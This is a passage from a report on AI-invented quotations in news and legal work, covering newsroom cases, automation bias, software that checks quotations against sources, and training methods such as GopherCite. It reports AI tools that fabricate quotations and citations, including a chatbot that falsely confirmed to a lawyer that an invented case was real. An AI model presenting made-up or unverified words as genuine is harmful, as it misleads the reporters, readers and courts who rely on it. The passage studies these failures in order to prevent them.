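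Checking for AI errors should also cause less friction than checking for fabrication by reporters. Coleman feared that hinting at doubt would destroy Cooke's trust in him, and Fehrle found that Relotius's department misread mutual checking as mistrust. An editor can ask whether a quotation came from software without accusing the reporter of dishonesty. This works best if the editor asks about every quotation, since reporters may not remember which ones passed through an AI assistant.

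Audits are harder to apply to AI fabrications. The Times could retrace Blair's stories because the fabrications had one author, and an auditor could check Vandermeersch's newsletter in the same way. But if a whole newsroom uses the same assistant, its errors may be scattered across the work of many honest reporters, with no shared motive or habit to connect them. An auditor would first need a record of which quotations came through the assistant. There would be no reporter's notes from the assistant to consult, and a saved conversation shows only what it returned, so the auditor would still have to compare each quotation with its original source.

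## Whether verification is weakening in newsrooms

In interviews for *On Controlled Change* (2025), Dutch journalists named the erosion of verification by AI as one of their most significant concerns. Evidence could test whether newsrooms compare a smaller share of published quotations with their sources than they used to, and whether AI is one of the reasons. Checking could have declined without AI being a cause, since staff cuts would also reduce it.

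Counting scandals can't settle either part, because the number of false quotations that become public depends on how many get into drafts, how many of those the newsroom catches, and how many of the rest outsiders notice. That number can rise even if newsroom checking hasn't weakened. Suppose 100 get into drafts, editors catch 80, and readers notice a quarter of the other 20, so five become public. If AI doubles the number in drafts and editors still catch four in five, ten become public. Ten also become public if the number in drafts stays at 100 but readers notice half of those that editors miss.

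A better test would compare quotations from public speeches with recordings of those speeches, using half published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and half published recently. This would show whether accuracy had fallen. To find out why, researchers would also need to know which quotations had passed through an AI assistant and who had checked them. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so the available evidence is indirect.

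### Automation bias

People have little reason to keep checking a tool that is usually right. Researchers call the resulting over-reliance automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the tool did not flag. Printing an assistant's invented quotation is an error of commission. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained over-reliance by how people divide their attention, with busy people giving the least to whatever seems safest.

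If reporters check less as assistants improve, a better assistant could lead to more false quotations in print. Suppose reporters choose which quotations to check at random and every check catches any error. If an assistant gets 10 per cent of quotations wrong and the reporter checks nine in ten, 1 per cent of the published quotations will be false. If the assistant gets only 2 per cent wrong but the reporter checks two in ten, 1.6 per cent will be false.

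The clearest experiment comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The experiment is an imperfect guide to newsrooms, because its errors were not rare and because reporters, unlike radiologists, often have a recording that would settle the matter.

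Reviewing a finished text is closer to an editor's job. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent and were often highly confident even when they missed hidden defects in its work. They checked the work, but some checks were too general to expose the defects, and some participants misread evidence of them.

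Telling reviewers that a tool is reliable may also be harmful. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), language models reviewed drafts, 30 per cent of which contained a wrong figure. When told that the error rate was 3 per cent, the models looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of cases. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure got through. Human reviewers might behave differently.

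These experiments probably overstate the problem for journalists. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts doing work from their own field, and three other studies with similar designs found much weaker evidence of it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports conflicting results on whether time pressure, such as a deadline, makes the bias worse.

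The effort that checking takes seems to matter more consistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra work. A link beside a quotation makes checking easier, but only for people who open it. Pew Research Center, which tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in about 1 per cent of visits to pages with such a summary. People describe themselves as more careful. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), half of those who had seen AI answers in search said they trusted them, and many said they verified them, especially on health or politics. Both findings concern the public, and a reporter preparing a story has more reason to click.

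### More AI and less time

Journalists are using AI more. Cision, which sells software to public relations firms, surveyed nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*). The share who use no AI fell from 33 to 21 per cent in a year, and 43 per cent now use it for research and fact-checking (RBR, *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption*). A survey by Muck Rack, a rival company, found that AI use had risen from 77 to 82 per cent (Media Minute, *Tool Of The Trade*).

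The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* has the most careful sample, 1,004 British journalists surveyed in late 2024. Only 12 per cent used AI at least monthly to check facts or assess sources. Forty-four per cent said their main outlet had rules on human oversight of AI, and 32 per cent said it offered training.

The published results of these surveys don't show how often journalists compare an AI-supplied quotation with its source. Even "fact-checking with AI" could mean asking a chatbot whether a quotation is real, which is a poor check, or using software to find the right minute of a three-hour recording, which makes a good check easier.

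Journalists seem to have less time for checking. In Cision's survey, 49 per cent of journalists named tight budgets, staff cuts and growing workloads as a top challenge, up from 29 per cent the year before. The Reuters Institute found that frequent AI users were more likely than others to feel that they spent too much time on low-level tasks. It suggests that AI may create such tasks, including checking the AI's output, or that overloaded journalists may turn to AI for help.

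The business site Quartz is an extreme case. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one byline on 8 October. They were part of a daily output of about 20,000 words, most of it rewritten from other sources. Over an eight-hour day, 52 articles is about one every nine minutes. One person could hardly trace the quotations at that speed, though Waugh does not report that any were false.

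A newsroom can use AI without producing more stories. At Cleveland's Plain Dealer, an AI "rewrite desk" turns reporters' material into stories. Leila Atassi, an editor who oversees it, told CJR that reporters file as many stories as before and have gained a day a week for reporting in the field. She has an interest in the experiment's success, but if she is right, reporters there have more time to check quotations. Later, while a reporter was on her honeymoon, the same newsroom's website put her name on a story that she had neither written nor reviewed, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's list of such cases.

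In April 2026, an AI tool at the American newspaper chain McClatchy produced a Sacramento Bee article about sexual assault allegations in which one sentence confused the experiences of different accusers. The tool, called the Content Scaling Agent, rewrites published stories for different audiences. The reporters of the original story had reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, but missed the error. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) suggests that they missed it because the tool had given them an extra layer of work. They may also have trusted the tool too readily, a tendency known as automation bias, since staff were told that it "does not add, change, or invent facts". The Bee removed the sentence without publishing a correction. A McClatchy executive said only that an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from.

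The broadest evidence comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran 186,507 articles, published online by 1,528 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers then checked a sample and found invented or incorrect claims, including fabricated quotations, in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of 100 labelled human-written.

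So false claims in AI-written articles often get past whatever checking these newspapers do, but this doesn't show that the newspapers used to check more. AI use was also more common at smaller newspapers, which may never have checked much. The share of articles using AI was 9.3 per cent at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at those above it.

### Deception and honest error

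Many of the cases on Tobitt's list involve people who used AI to deceive editors, whereas the five cases described earlier involve professionals who trusted a tool. A newsroom prevents deception mainly by checking who its contributors are, and errors from trusted tools by comparing quotations with their sources.

Wired, Business Insider and other outlets removed articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in 2025, after concluding or suspecting that they were AI fabrications. Wired became suspicious because of an unusual request for payment. It admitted that the story had not been properly fact-checked or read by a senior editor, though first-time contributors should generally get both checks. This is direct evidence that checks were missed, but only for one story.

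Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto magazine The Local, investigated another freelancer, Victoria Goldiee, after she sent him a pitch. He contacted people quoted in her published articles, and several denied having spoken to her. One of them, the law professor Elaine Sutherland, said the invented quotation was "the sort of thing I might say". The editor who had published that article said the quotations had not made him suspicious because they were what he would have expected those people to say. Sally Augustin, quoted in a design magazine, was not sure whether she had spoken to Goldiee and was happy for the quotation to remain.

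Stolen quotations can be harder to catch than invented ones. In 2026 the journal Science published an article by someone impersonating Caroline Williams, a science journalist. Two of its quotations had appeared in earlier stories by other writers, so an editor who searched for them would have found them in print. Science's editors had dealt with the impostor only by email, and removed the article about three months after publishing it.

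Even a careful comparison with the source can fail to expose a fake expert. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, could not verify that "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" exists, although news outlets had quoted her more than 30 times in recent months. A reporter could copy her emailed comments exactly, and a fact-checker could get them confirmed by writing back, even if she did not exist. Real people also send reporters comments written by AI, as Russell and colleagues suspect happened in one article from a Californian paper. Those quotations are genuine, because the speaker chose to issue the words.

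A May 2026 case at the Danish newspaper Berlingske looks more like honest error. A journalist used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received the article and made up the results. The newspaper removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. Its editor-in-chief said its rules already required journalists to process whatever an AI tool returned.

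### Evidence against a decline

Newspapers made many mistakes before journalists used chatbots. In a study published in 2005, the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked sources for stories in 14 American newspapers to check those stories for errors. They found errors in 61 per cent of local news and feature stories. The figure covers many kinds of error, so it is not a rate of misquotation, but it is strong evidence that newsrooms did not verify everything even then.

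Human error may still be the larger problem in total, because people write far more of the articles. If Russell and colleagues' small samples are representative, AI-generated articles with false claims made up about 2.1 per cent of all published articles (41 per cent of the 5.24 per cent that were AI-generated). Human-written articles with false claims made up about 4.5 per cent (5 per cent of the 90.85 per cent that were human-written).

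The increase in discovered cases may also reflect more searching. After Press Gazette's reporting on Blanchard, Business Insider reviewed its first-person essays and removed 38 in all. Without that review, most would probably still be online. Complaints of every kind to IPSO, the British press regulator, rose by about a third in 2025, from 4,879 to 6,534, according to Press Gazette. That rise could mean worse journalism or more vigilant readers.

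Newsrooms have also reacted by dismissing or suspending several of the journalists responsible, and the Norwegian press council ruled against Nettavisen. Ars Technica's new rules forbid staff to use AI to "generate, extract, or summarise" material that they then attribute to a named source. The rules would have barred Benj Edwards's method even if his tool had worked. The Times's memo to freelancers, which Pugliese published in full, allows them to use generative AI for high-level brainstorming but not to enter any material for their Times work into it. Taken literally, this would also stop a freelancer from using an AI assistant to compare a draft's quotations with a transcript.

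Newsrooms have tightened identity checks most visibly. The Ottawa Citizen published three opinion pieces by "Daniel Robson", who it now believes was not a real person. It requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist and pose for a photograph. An editor at The Tyee (2026) asked the sender of a suspicious pitch for a video call. *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025) describes similar changes after Press Gazette exposed a widely quoted psychologist who did not exist.

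The earlier cases showed that a rule is weak evidence of what people do. The Australian site Crikey admitted that it had never sent its guidelines to a contributor who broke them. Russell and colleagues looked for public AI policies at 200 American newspapers and found none at 186 of them.

A general decline in checking is unproven. It is more likely that the amount of material that needs checking has grown faster than the time journalists have to check it. The effect on readers could be much the same, but the remedy would be different, because reporters who were reminded to be careful would still lack the time to check everything.

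### Who is responsible

The New York Times blamed its reporter for the invented Poilievre quotation, and there is a good case for doing so. The reporter chooses the words that go into the article and is usually the only person who knows when they came from an AI assistant. Emily Bell, whom Peter Vandermeersch misquoted, wrote about his apology in a CJR article whose subheading includes the words "there's little accountability in blaming a chatbot".

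Others blame managers. Hune-Brown describes publications that are easy to deceive because they have cut their fact-checkers and overworked their editors. Futurism reported that when Quartz's previous owner sold the site in 2025, the staff union accused its chief executive of firing the editorial staff after "loading it up with AI slop". A union in contract talks is not a neutral witness, but the complaint is persuasive wherever managers choose the tool and set the number of stories. It is unreasonable to put all the blame for an unchecked quotation on a reporter who gets nine minutes for an article.

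The companies that make the tools also share responsibility for errors. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, notes that an error may be the fault of whoever wrote the training data, the tool's developer or its user. A developer can't check a newspaper's article, but it decides whether its product puts quotation marks around a summary. McClatchy, a newspaper company, owns its tool, so the same managers are responsible for how it works, what staff hear about it and how much time staff have to review its output.

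These positions conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper and the reporter whose name is on the story both owe readers accurate quotations, whatever software they used. Whether a manager or a developer made the mistake more likely is a separate question, and the answer is more useful for preventing future mistakes.

### When a false quotation becomes a source

Publication makes a false quotation harder to detect. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* describes an AI-assisted story in India's Economic Times that attributed a fabricated quotation to the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz. The quotation spread beyond the article, which search engines had indexed, so anyone who then searched for the words would have found them in a large newspaper.

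An AI research assistant can retrieve such an article as easily as a person can. It might quote the page exactly and link to it, and the quotation would pass a check for a verbatim match because the words are on the page. The Poilievre quotation stood uncorrected on the Times's website for more than two weeks, long enough for other writers and assistants to pick it up. Automated publishing could speed up the spread. Gizmodo's *Quartz’s New AI Slop Is Regurgitated AI Slop* reported that in 2025 an AI writer at Quartz was drawing on articles that were themselves AI-generated.

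People also pass on unearned trust. Les Perreaux, who edits the Canadian magazine Policy Options, accepted an article by Robson partly because other Canadian outlets had already published him. Perreaux called this a "trust cascade", in which being published becomes a credential. Copies of an article can also stay online after the original is removed. A small Florida paper took down a column by "Ervin Hoskins", a fake byline that OpenAI traced to an Iranian influence operation, but what appears to be the same column was still on another local paper's website in October. Checking provenance therefore requires going back past every article to the original source.

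Courts have also had trouble with invented quotations from judgments. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited and quoted decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got a reply confirming that it was. The airline's lawyers had looked for the decisions and could not find them.

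Fabrications are easier to catch and punish in court filings than in newspapers. Judgments are mostly public, opposing lawyers have a reason to look them up, and a judge can punish whoever signed the filing. A newspaper interview usually leaves no public record. The person quoted has the most reason to check the quotation, but may never see the article or, like Augustin, may not mind.

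## Checking quotations against their sources with software

Once a reporter has the text of a source, a computer can search it for a quotation in a fraction of a second. Developers have built that search into AI research tools in two main ways. In one design, the language model writes the quotation and a separate program looks for it in the source. In the other, the model only points to a passage and a program copies the words from it.

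### When the model writes and a program checks

A checking program works through a draft in this order:

1. It finds each quotation, along with the speaker and source that the draft gives for it.
2. It fetches the source and saves a copy. If it gets no usable text, it returns "source not readable" and stops.
3. It normalises both texts, so that differences in spacing, dashes and the shape of quotation marks no longer count.
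4. It searches the source for a verbatim match.
5. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, it searches for the pieces on either side, in order. It skips words in square brackets, because those are the writer's own.
6. If there is still no match, it looks for the most similar passage. If one is close, it returns "altered", and if none is, it returns "not found".
7. It confirms that the source attributes the words to the same speaker. If somebody else said them, it returns "not found" for the speaker in the draft and shows who did say them.
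8. If the words and speaker both agree, it returns "matched". With every result, it shows the passage and the text around it.

Quotations can be hard for a program to identify because writers also put quotation marks around titles, nicknames and words they distrust, and a long quotation can run over several paragraphs with only one closing mark. Columbia Journalism Review's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* describes testing a quote-extraction tool against articles that people had annotated by hand. This testing matters because the later steps won't check any quotation that the program misses at the first step.

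Normalising prevents many false alarms. *Verifiable by Construction*, the medical test described earlier, ignored capital letters, extra spaces, types of dash and the guidelines' own reference numbers. Only 44.8 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched exactly, and another 23.9 per cent matched after normalising. A program can also normalise too much. If it removed all punctuation, it could not tell "No, cuts are coming" from "No cuts are coming".

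Ellipses need stricter rules in a newsroom than in a medical test. *Verifiable by Construction* accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if its pieces appeared in the right order anywhere in the same section, and it ignored pieces shorter than ten characters. Under that rule, a reporter could join two remarks made an hour apart or insert an invented "never" between two ellipses. A newsroom's program should check every piece and display whatever the writer left out. Brackets carry a similar risk. If a mayor said "I will close it" about a library, a draft could read "I will close [the hospital]", and the words outside the brackets would still match.

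The search for a similar passage needs a threshold for accepting a match. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how original a research paper is, scores how well each generated quotation lines up with the source and accepts scores above 0.6. It halves the score if the matching pieces are scattered, which should exclude quotations assembled from distant pages. If a quotation fails, the system also withdraws any finding against the paper's originality that has no other verified evidence. Newsrooms could do something similar, since a claim that relies on a quotation not found in the source also needs checking.

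A loose threshold is dangerous because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in fiction, checks quotations from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments. Suppose a newsroom program accepted a single fragment as proof, and Marsh told a council meeting, "We will not raise fares this year unless fuel costs rise." The program would pass the misquotation "We will raise fares this year" because "raise fares this year" is in the source. It should therefore label every near match "altered" and mark the differences.

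Confirming who said a quotation is easy when a transcript names each speaker, but harder in ordinary prose. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) tested programs on more than 35,000 quotations from 22 English novels. The best program found the right speaker 94.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 99.3 per cent when the text named the speaker beside the quotation, and 89.3 per cent when the narrator did not introduce the speaker. The program also had a list of the characters, and a news page doesn't supply a similar list of speakers.

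The program must also keep "not found" separate from "source not readable", or it will flag honest writers' quotations as invented. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi reports that automatic verification agreed with a person's labels on only 46 per cent of a hand-checked sample, partly because the software could not tell nonexistent citations from those its databases did not cover. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes a checker that labels doubtful references "unresolved". In a hand check of 100 references, 97 per cent of the "existing" labels were correct, as were 88 per cent of the "fabricated" labels and 43 per cent of the "unresolved" labels. A person could therefore settle more than half of the unresolved references, which is a good reason to have them checked by hand.

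### When the model points and a program copies

Anthropic offers the second design as Citations, a feature for developers who build products on its Claude models. Willison (January 2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, described the feature as needing "quite a bit of assembly".

According to *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature, software first splits each document into sentences. The model writes its answer and adds references to particular sentences in a standard format. Software then converts each reference into the text of the passage and its location, such as a page number or a range of characters. In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the model cites the document for the colour of the grass, the software returns the first sentence and its location. Developers can also divide a document themselves, which suits transcripts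 because each person's remark can be a separate block.

The model can choose the wrong sentence, but it can't change the sentence's wording. If it finds no good quotation, it can only point to a poor one or to none. This prevents the invented and altered wording that the first design has to catch afterwards.

The protection covers only the copied text. The model still writes the rest of the answer, so it could write that Marsh had declared fares "safe for good" and attach a pointer to her real sentence about fuel costs. A careful product would put quotation marks only around words that the program had copied. Dylan Freedman and James O'Toole of The New York Times recommended this kind of design at a conference in May. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026) says they constrain a tool's output so that it can't present an unsupported claim as a verified one. The Citations feature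 also can't cite a scanned document with no extractable text, and it doesn't guarantee a citation for every fact a developer asks for.

Other systems let the model write the quotation but restrict which words it can use. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes FullCite, which tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document's identifier or a quoted snippet. While the model writes a snippet, FullCite allows only tokens that match the source. Zhang and colleagues built a method that determines when to start copying, how long a passage to propose and how much of it to keep.

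The FullCite researchers also tried a repair method, in which the model writes freely and software replaces any snippet not found in the document with the most similar one that is. This would fix small copying errors. But it could also replace an invented quotation with a real sentence that means something else, and the user might never learn that the model had made anything up.

None of these methods ensures that the model picks the right passage. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions about research papers using only text copied from them. For 100 pairs of a query and a passage, annotators marked the relevant words. The best system scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of selected words that were relevant with the share of relevant words selected, and the best general language model scored 48.7. The task is subjective,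 which explains part of the shortfall. For one query, the annotators marked 2 per cent of one passage and 76 per cent of another.

A second search can make up for some poorly chosen quotations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, another model searched the same sections for evidence missing from Claude Opus 5's quotations, which raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent.

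### An exact quotation that misleads

Marsh's sentence about fares shows how little a result reveals about fairness. Here are five quotations that a draft might attribute to her, with the result that a well-built checking program would return:

| Quotation in the draft | Result | Fair to Marsh? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will not raise fares this year unless fuel costs rise" | Matched | Yes |
| "We won't raise fares this year unless fuel costs rise" | Altered | Yes, though not exact |
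| "We will raise fares this year" | Altered | No, it reverses her meaning |
| "Passengers come first" | Not found | No, she never said it |
| "We will not raise fares this year" | Matched | No, it drops her condition |

In the last row, every step of the check works, but the reader still learns of a promise that Marsh did not make.

Pointing to whole sentences prevents this cut, because the smallest passage the program can copy includes "unless fuel costs rise". It would not help if Marsh had put the condition in a separate sentence, such as "That depends on fuel." The reporter could also shorten the copied sentence later. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025), which introduces two small models that write their own quotations, counts the ability to shorten them as an advantage. Journalists also need to shorten quotations, but that ability makes the misleading cut possible.

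When a quotation stops before the end of a sentence, software could show the rest and highlight words such as "unless", "if" and "but". Deciding whether the omission matters takes judgement. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) proposes a method for examining student dissertations that includes a step in which an examiner or a language model looks for selective quotation. The pilot tested only whether references existed and had the right details, so that step remains untested there.

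Translation can cause the opposite problem, making a genuine quotation fail the check. If Marsh had spoken Spanish, an accurate English version would not match the transcript. Machine-translating the transcript would not help much, because two good translations of the same sentence often differ. The program should search for the original Spanish words instead, and somebody who reads both languages should check the translation.

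A faulty transcript can make the program accept a wrong quotation and flag a correct one. If automatic captions turned "We will not raise fares" into "We will now raise fares", the program would label the quotation "matched" if a reporter had copied the error, and "altered" if the reporter had listened to the recording and written "not".

Speakers also quote other people. Suppose Marsh says, "The bus company told me, 'Passengers can afford to pay more.' I disagree." A draft that attributes "Passengers can afford to pay more" to Marsh will pass both the word search and a simple speaker check, because the words fall within her remarks. Inner quotation marks would help the program catch the error, but automatic transcripts often leave them out.

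Finally, the source itself may contain a false quotation, like the New York Times article that included an invented quotation attributed to Poilievre. The program should therefore show whether it searched the transcript of a recording, an original document or another news article.

### Legal research tools with access to sources

AI research tools can give false answers even when they have access to sources. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before they answer. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The tools did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries.

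The published version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), reports that Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42 per cent. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent of queries. One false answer relied on a paragraph about court deadlines that does not exist.

These error rates include citations of real sources that did not support the statement attached to them. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that such errors are harder to detect than invented cases. A lawyer can reject an invented case as soon as a search fails to find it, but has to read and analyse a real one. Similarly, a reporter can dismiss an invented quotation after one search, but has to read past the quoted words in the source to catch the shortened promise about fares.

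beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the old figures because the products have changed since 2024. It also describes an April 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), another federal court reviewed filings in October whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the problem continued after the products in the study changed.

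*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) cites a study of 221,000 web addresses in which AI models fabricated between 3 and 13 per cent, even when they used retrieval. Software can easily detect a fabricated address, so there is little excuse for an assistant to show one to a user.

### Misses and false alarms

The most relevant test of checking tools is *Who Checks the Citations?*, from Princeton University. The researchers took excerpts from American legal briefs filed before 2022 and planted five kinds of error in half of them. They created misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". They also added 300 statements about court rulings that language models had written, most of them false. AI agents then used a legal database and web search to look for the errors.

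GPT-5 caught 95.2 per cent of the misquotations and 84.4 per cent of all errors, but only 40.8 per cent of its warnings were right. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, caught 62.8 per cent of all errors, and 76.1 per cent of its warnings were right. For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 would raise about 122 false alarms and Claude Code about 20. The researchers do not give the share of false alarms for misquotations alone.

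Many false alarms came from missing sources. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 per cent of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0 per cent. The agents also made mistakes that a simple search program would not. In a sample of GPT-5's misses, 36.7 per cent happened because it reached its limit of 30 steps, and 30.6 per cent because of faults such as stopping before it had checked everything. But the agents found more than ten citation mistakes that the lawyers had made themselves.

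Checkers for invented references do fairly well. In the dissertation pilot, Gemini Flash 3.5 caught 9 of 10 invented references and missed one whose title closely resembled a real publication's. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a language model with web search re-examined 75 references that a database check had rejected and found that 8 were real.

Software is much less reliable at judging whether a real source supports a claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, gave five checkers the same AI-written answers. The share of citations rated as unsupported ranged from about 3 to 18 per cent, depending on the checker. The researchers also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled.

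| Checker | Unsupported claims missed | Supported claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 46% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 4% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 3% | 75% |

These are older or smaller models, and a current leading model might do better. But any imperfect checker will still have a trade-off between the two kinds of mistake, and somebody has to choose the threshold.

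Goo and colleagues offer a way to choose it. People first collect n unsupported citations, and the checker gives each a score for how well supported it looks. To catch at least a share 1 − α of such errors, the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and flags every new citation that scores no higher than the k-th, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 known ones, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being flagged. This guarantee holds only if the new errors resemble the examples. A newsroom that set its threshold using crudely invented quotations might still miss subtle cuts to real ones. The guarantee also does not limit the number of false alarms.

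False alarms become a bigger problem when real errors are rare. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 quotations, 20 of them false, with a program that catches 95 per cent of false quotations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. It will give 19 correct warnings and 49 false ones. If most warnings are wrong, reporters may start to dismiss them all. A plain text search makes few mistakes once it has the right text, so it makes sense to use one to compare words, and to use language models to find sources and flag possible problems with meaning.

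### A procedure for newsrooms

Software can narrow down where a person needs to look, but it should not approve a quotation by itself. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) similarly warns newsrooms not to treat verification tools as definitive judges of what is real. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* treats anything a generative AI tool produces as "unvetted source material". The following procedure applies that principle to quotations:

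1. The writing software marks every quotation from an AI research assistant as unverified and stores the source beside it.
2. The checking program searches the source and shows the result with the surrounding text. Even "matched" does not remove the mark.
3. A person opens the original source, reads or listens to the passage in context, and confirms the words, the speaker, the occasion and the meaning.
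4. If the quotation is altered, the reporter restores the speaker's words or writes an accurate paraphrase. If it is not found, the reporter looks for another source or asks the speaker, and otherwise deletes both the quotation and any claim that depends on it.
5. If the program can't read the source, the reporter gets it another way or leaves the quotation out.
6. The person who opened the source removes the mark and records their name and the page or time in the recording.
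7. If anyone later changes the words inside the quotation marks, the software restores the mark. The publishing system refuses any article that still contains one.

The seventh step addresses late changes like those Rosenbaum blames for some of the errors in his book. The first step fails most easily, because a reporter who copies text from a chatbot into a notes file may lose the mark. A newsroom can guard against this by treating every quotation in a draft as unverified, wherever it came from. This adds work, but for a "matched" quotation the program has already found the passage, and the reporter only has to read it.

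The procedure would have worked differently in two cases from 2026. Given the text of Scott Shambaugh's blog post, the program would have failed almost immediately to match Ars Technica's quotations. Because his blog blocks AI agents, the reporter might have had to save the page from a browser first. The source of the Poilievre quotation was a video, so without a transcript the program would have returned "source not readable", and the quotation would have stayed marked until somebody listened to the speech.

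## Training models not to fabricate attributed claims

Software can catch a false quotation after a model has written it, but training can make the model less likely to write one. Most experiments on such training have used facts or citations, and one of the few to use quotations dates from 2022.

### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, a model with 280 billion weights. DeepMind built it to answer a question and support the answer with a quotation from a web page found through Google. The training had four steps:

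1. The researchers showed an existing model, Gopher, a few examples and had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Paid raters picked out good ones, in which the answer was a plausible reply and the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true.
2. Gopher learned to imitate the chosen answers.
3. Raters compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used 33,242 such pairs to train a smaller "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer.
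4. In reinforcement learning, GopherCite wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

After the second step, about 75 per cent of GopherCite's quotations matched the source exactly. To fix the rest, the researchers could restrict the model's choice of words within quotations so that it could only copy from the source.

The copying restriction guarantees that quotations are genuine, but the model still has to learn which words are worth quoting. When the original Gopher was given only this restriction and a few examples in its prompt, raters found just 21 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions both plausible and supported. After all four training steps, and with the reward model choosing the best of 16 attempts, the figure was 67 per cent.

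GopherCite always attempted an answer, but the system around it could replace a low-scoring answer with "I don't know". When the system declined 30 per cent of a set of short factual questions, more than 90 per cent of the remaining answers were plausible and supported, up from 80 per cent when it answered every question.

The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it could not detect a missing condition. It would have had no basis for giving "I will close the library" a lower score if the hypothetical mayor had then added a condition about the roof. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not rule out cherry-picked quotations.

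A complete quotation can also support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to attract mistakes, raters judged 59 per cent of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22 per cent both true and informative. This was partly because GopherCite had to quote something. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the model had little to quote in support of a correct answer.

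### Teaching a model to admit that it found nothing

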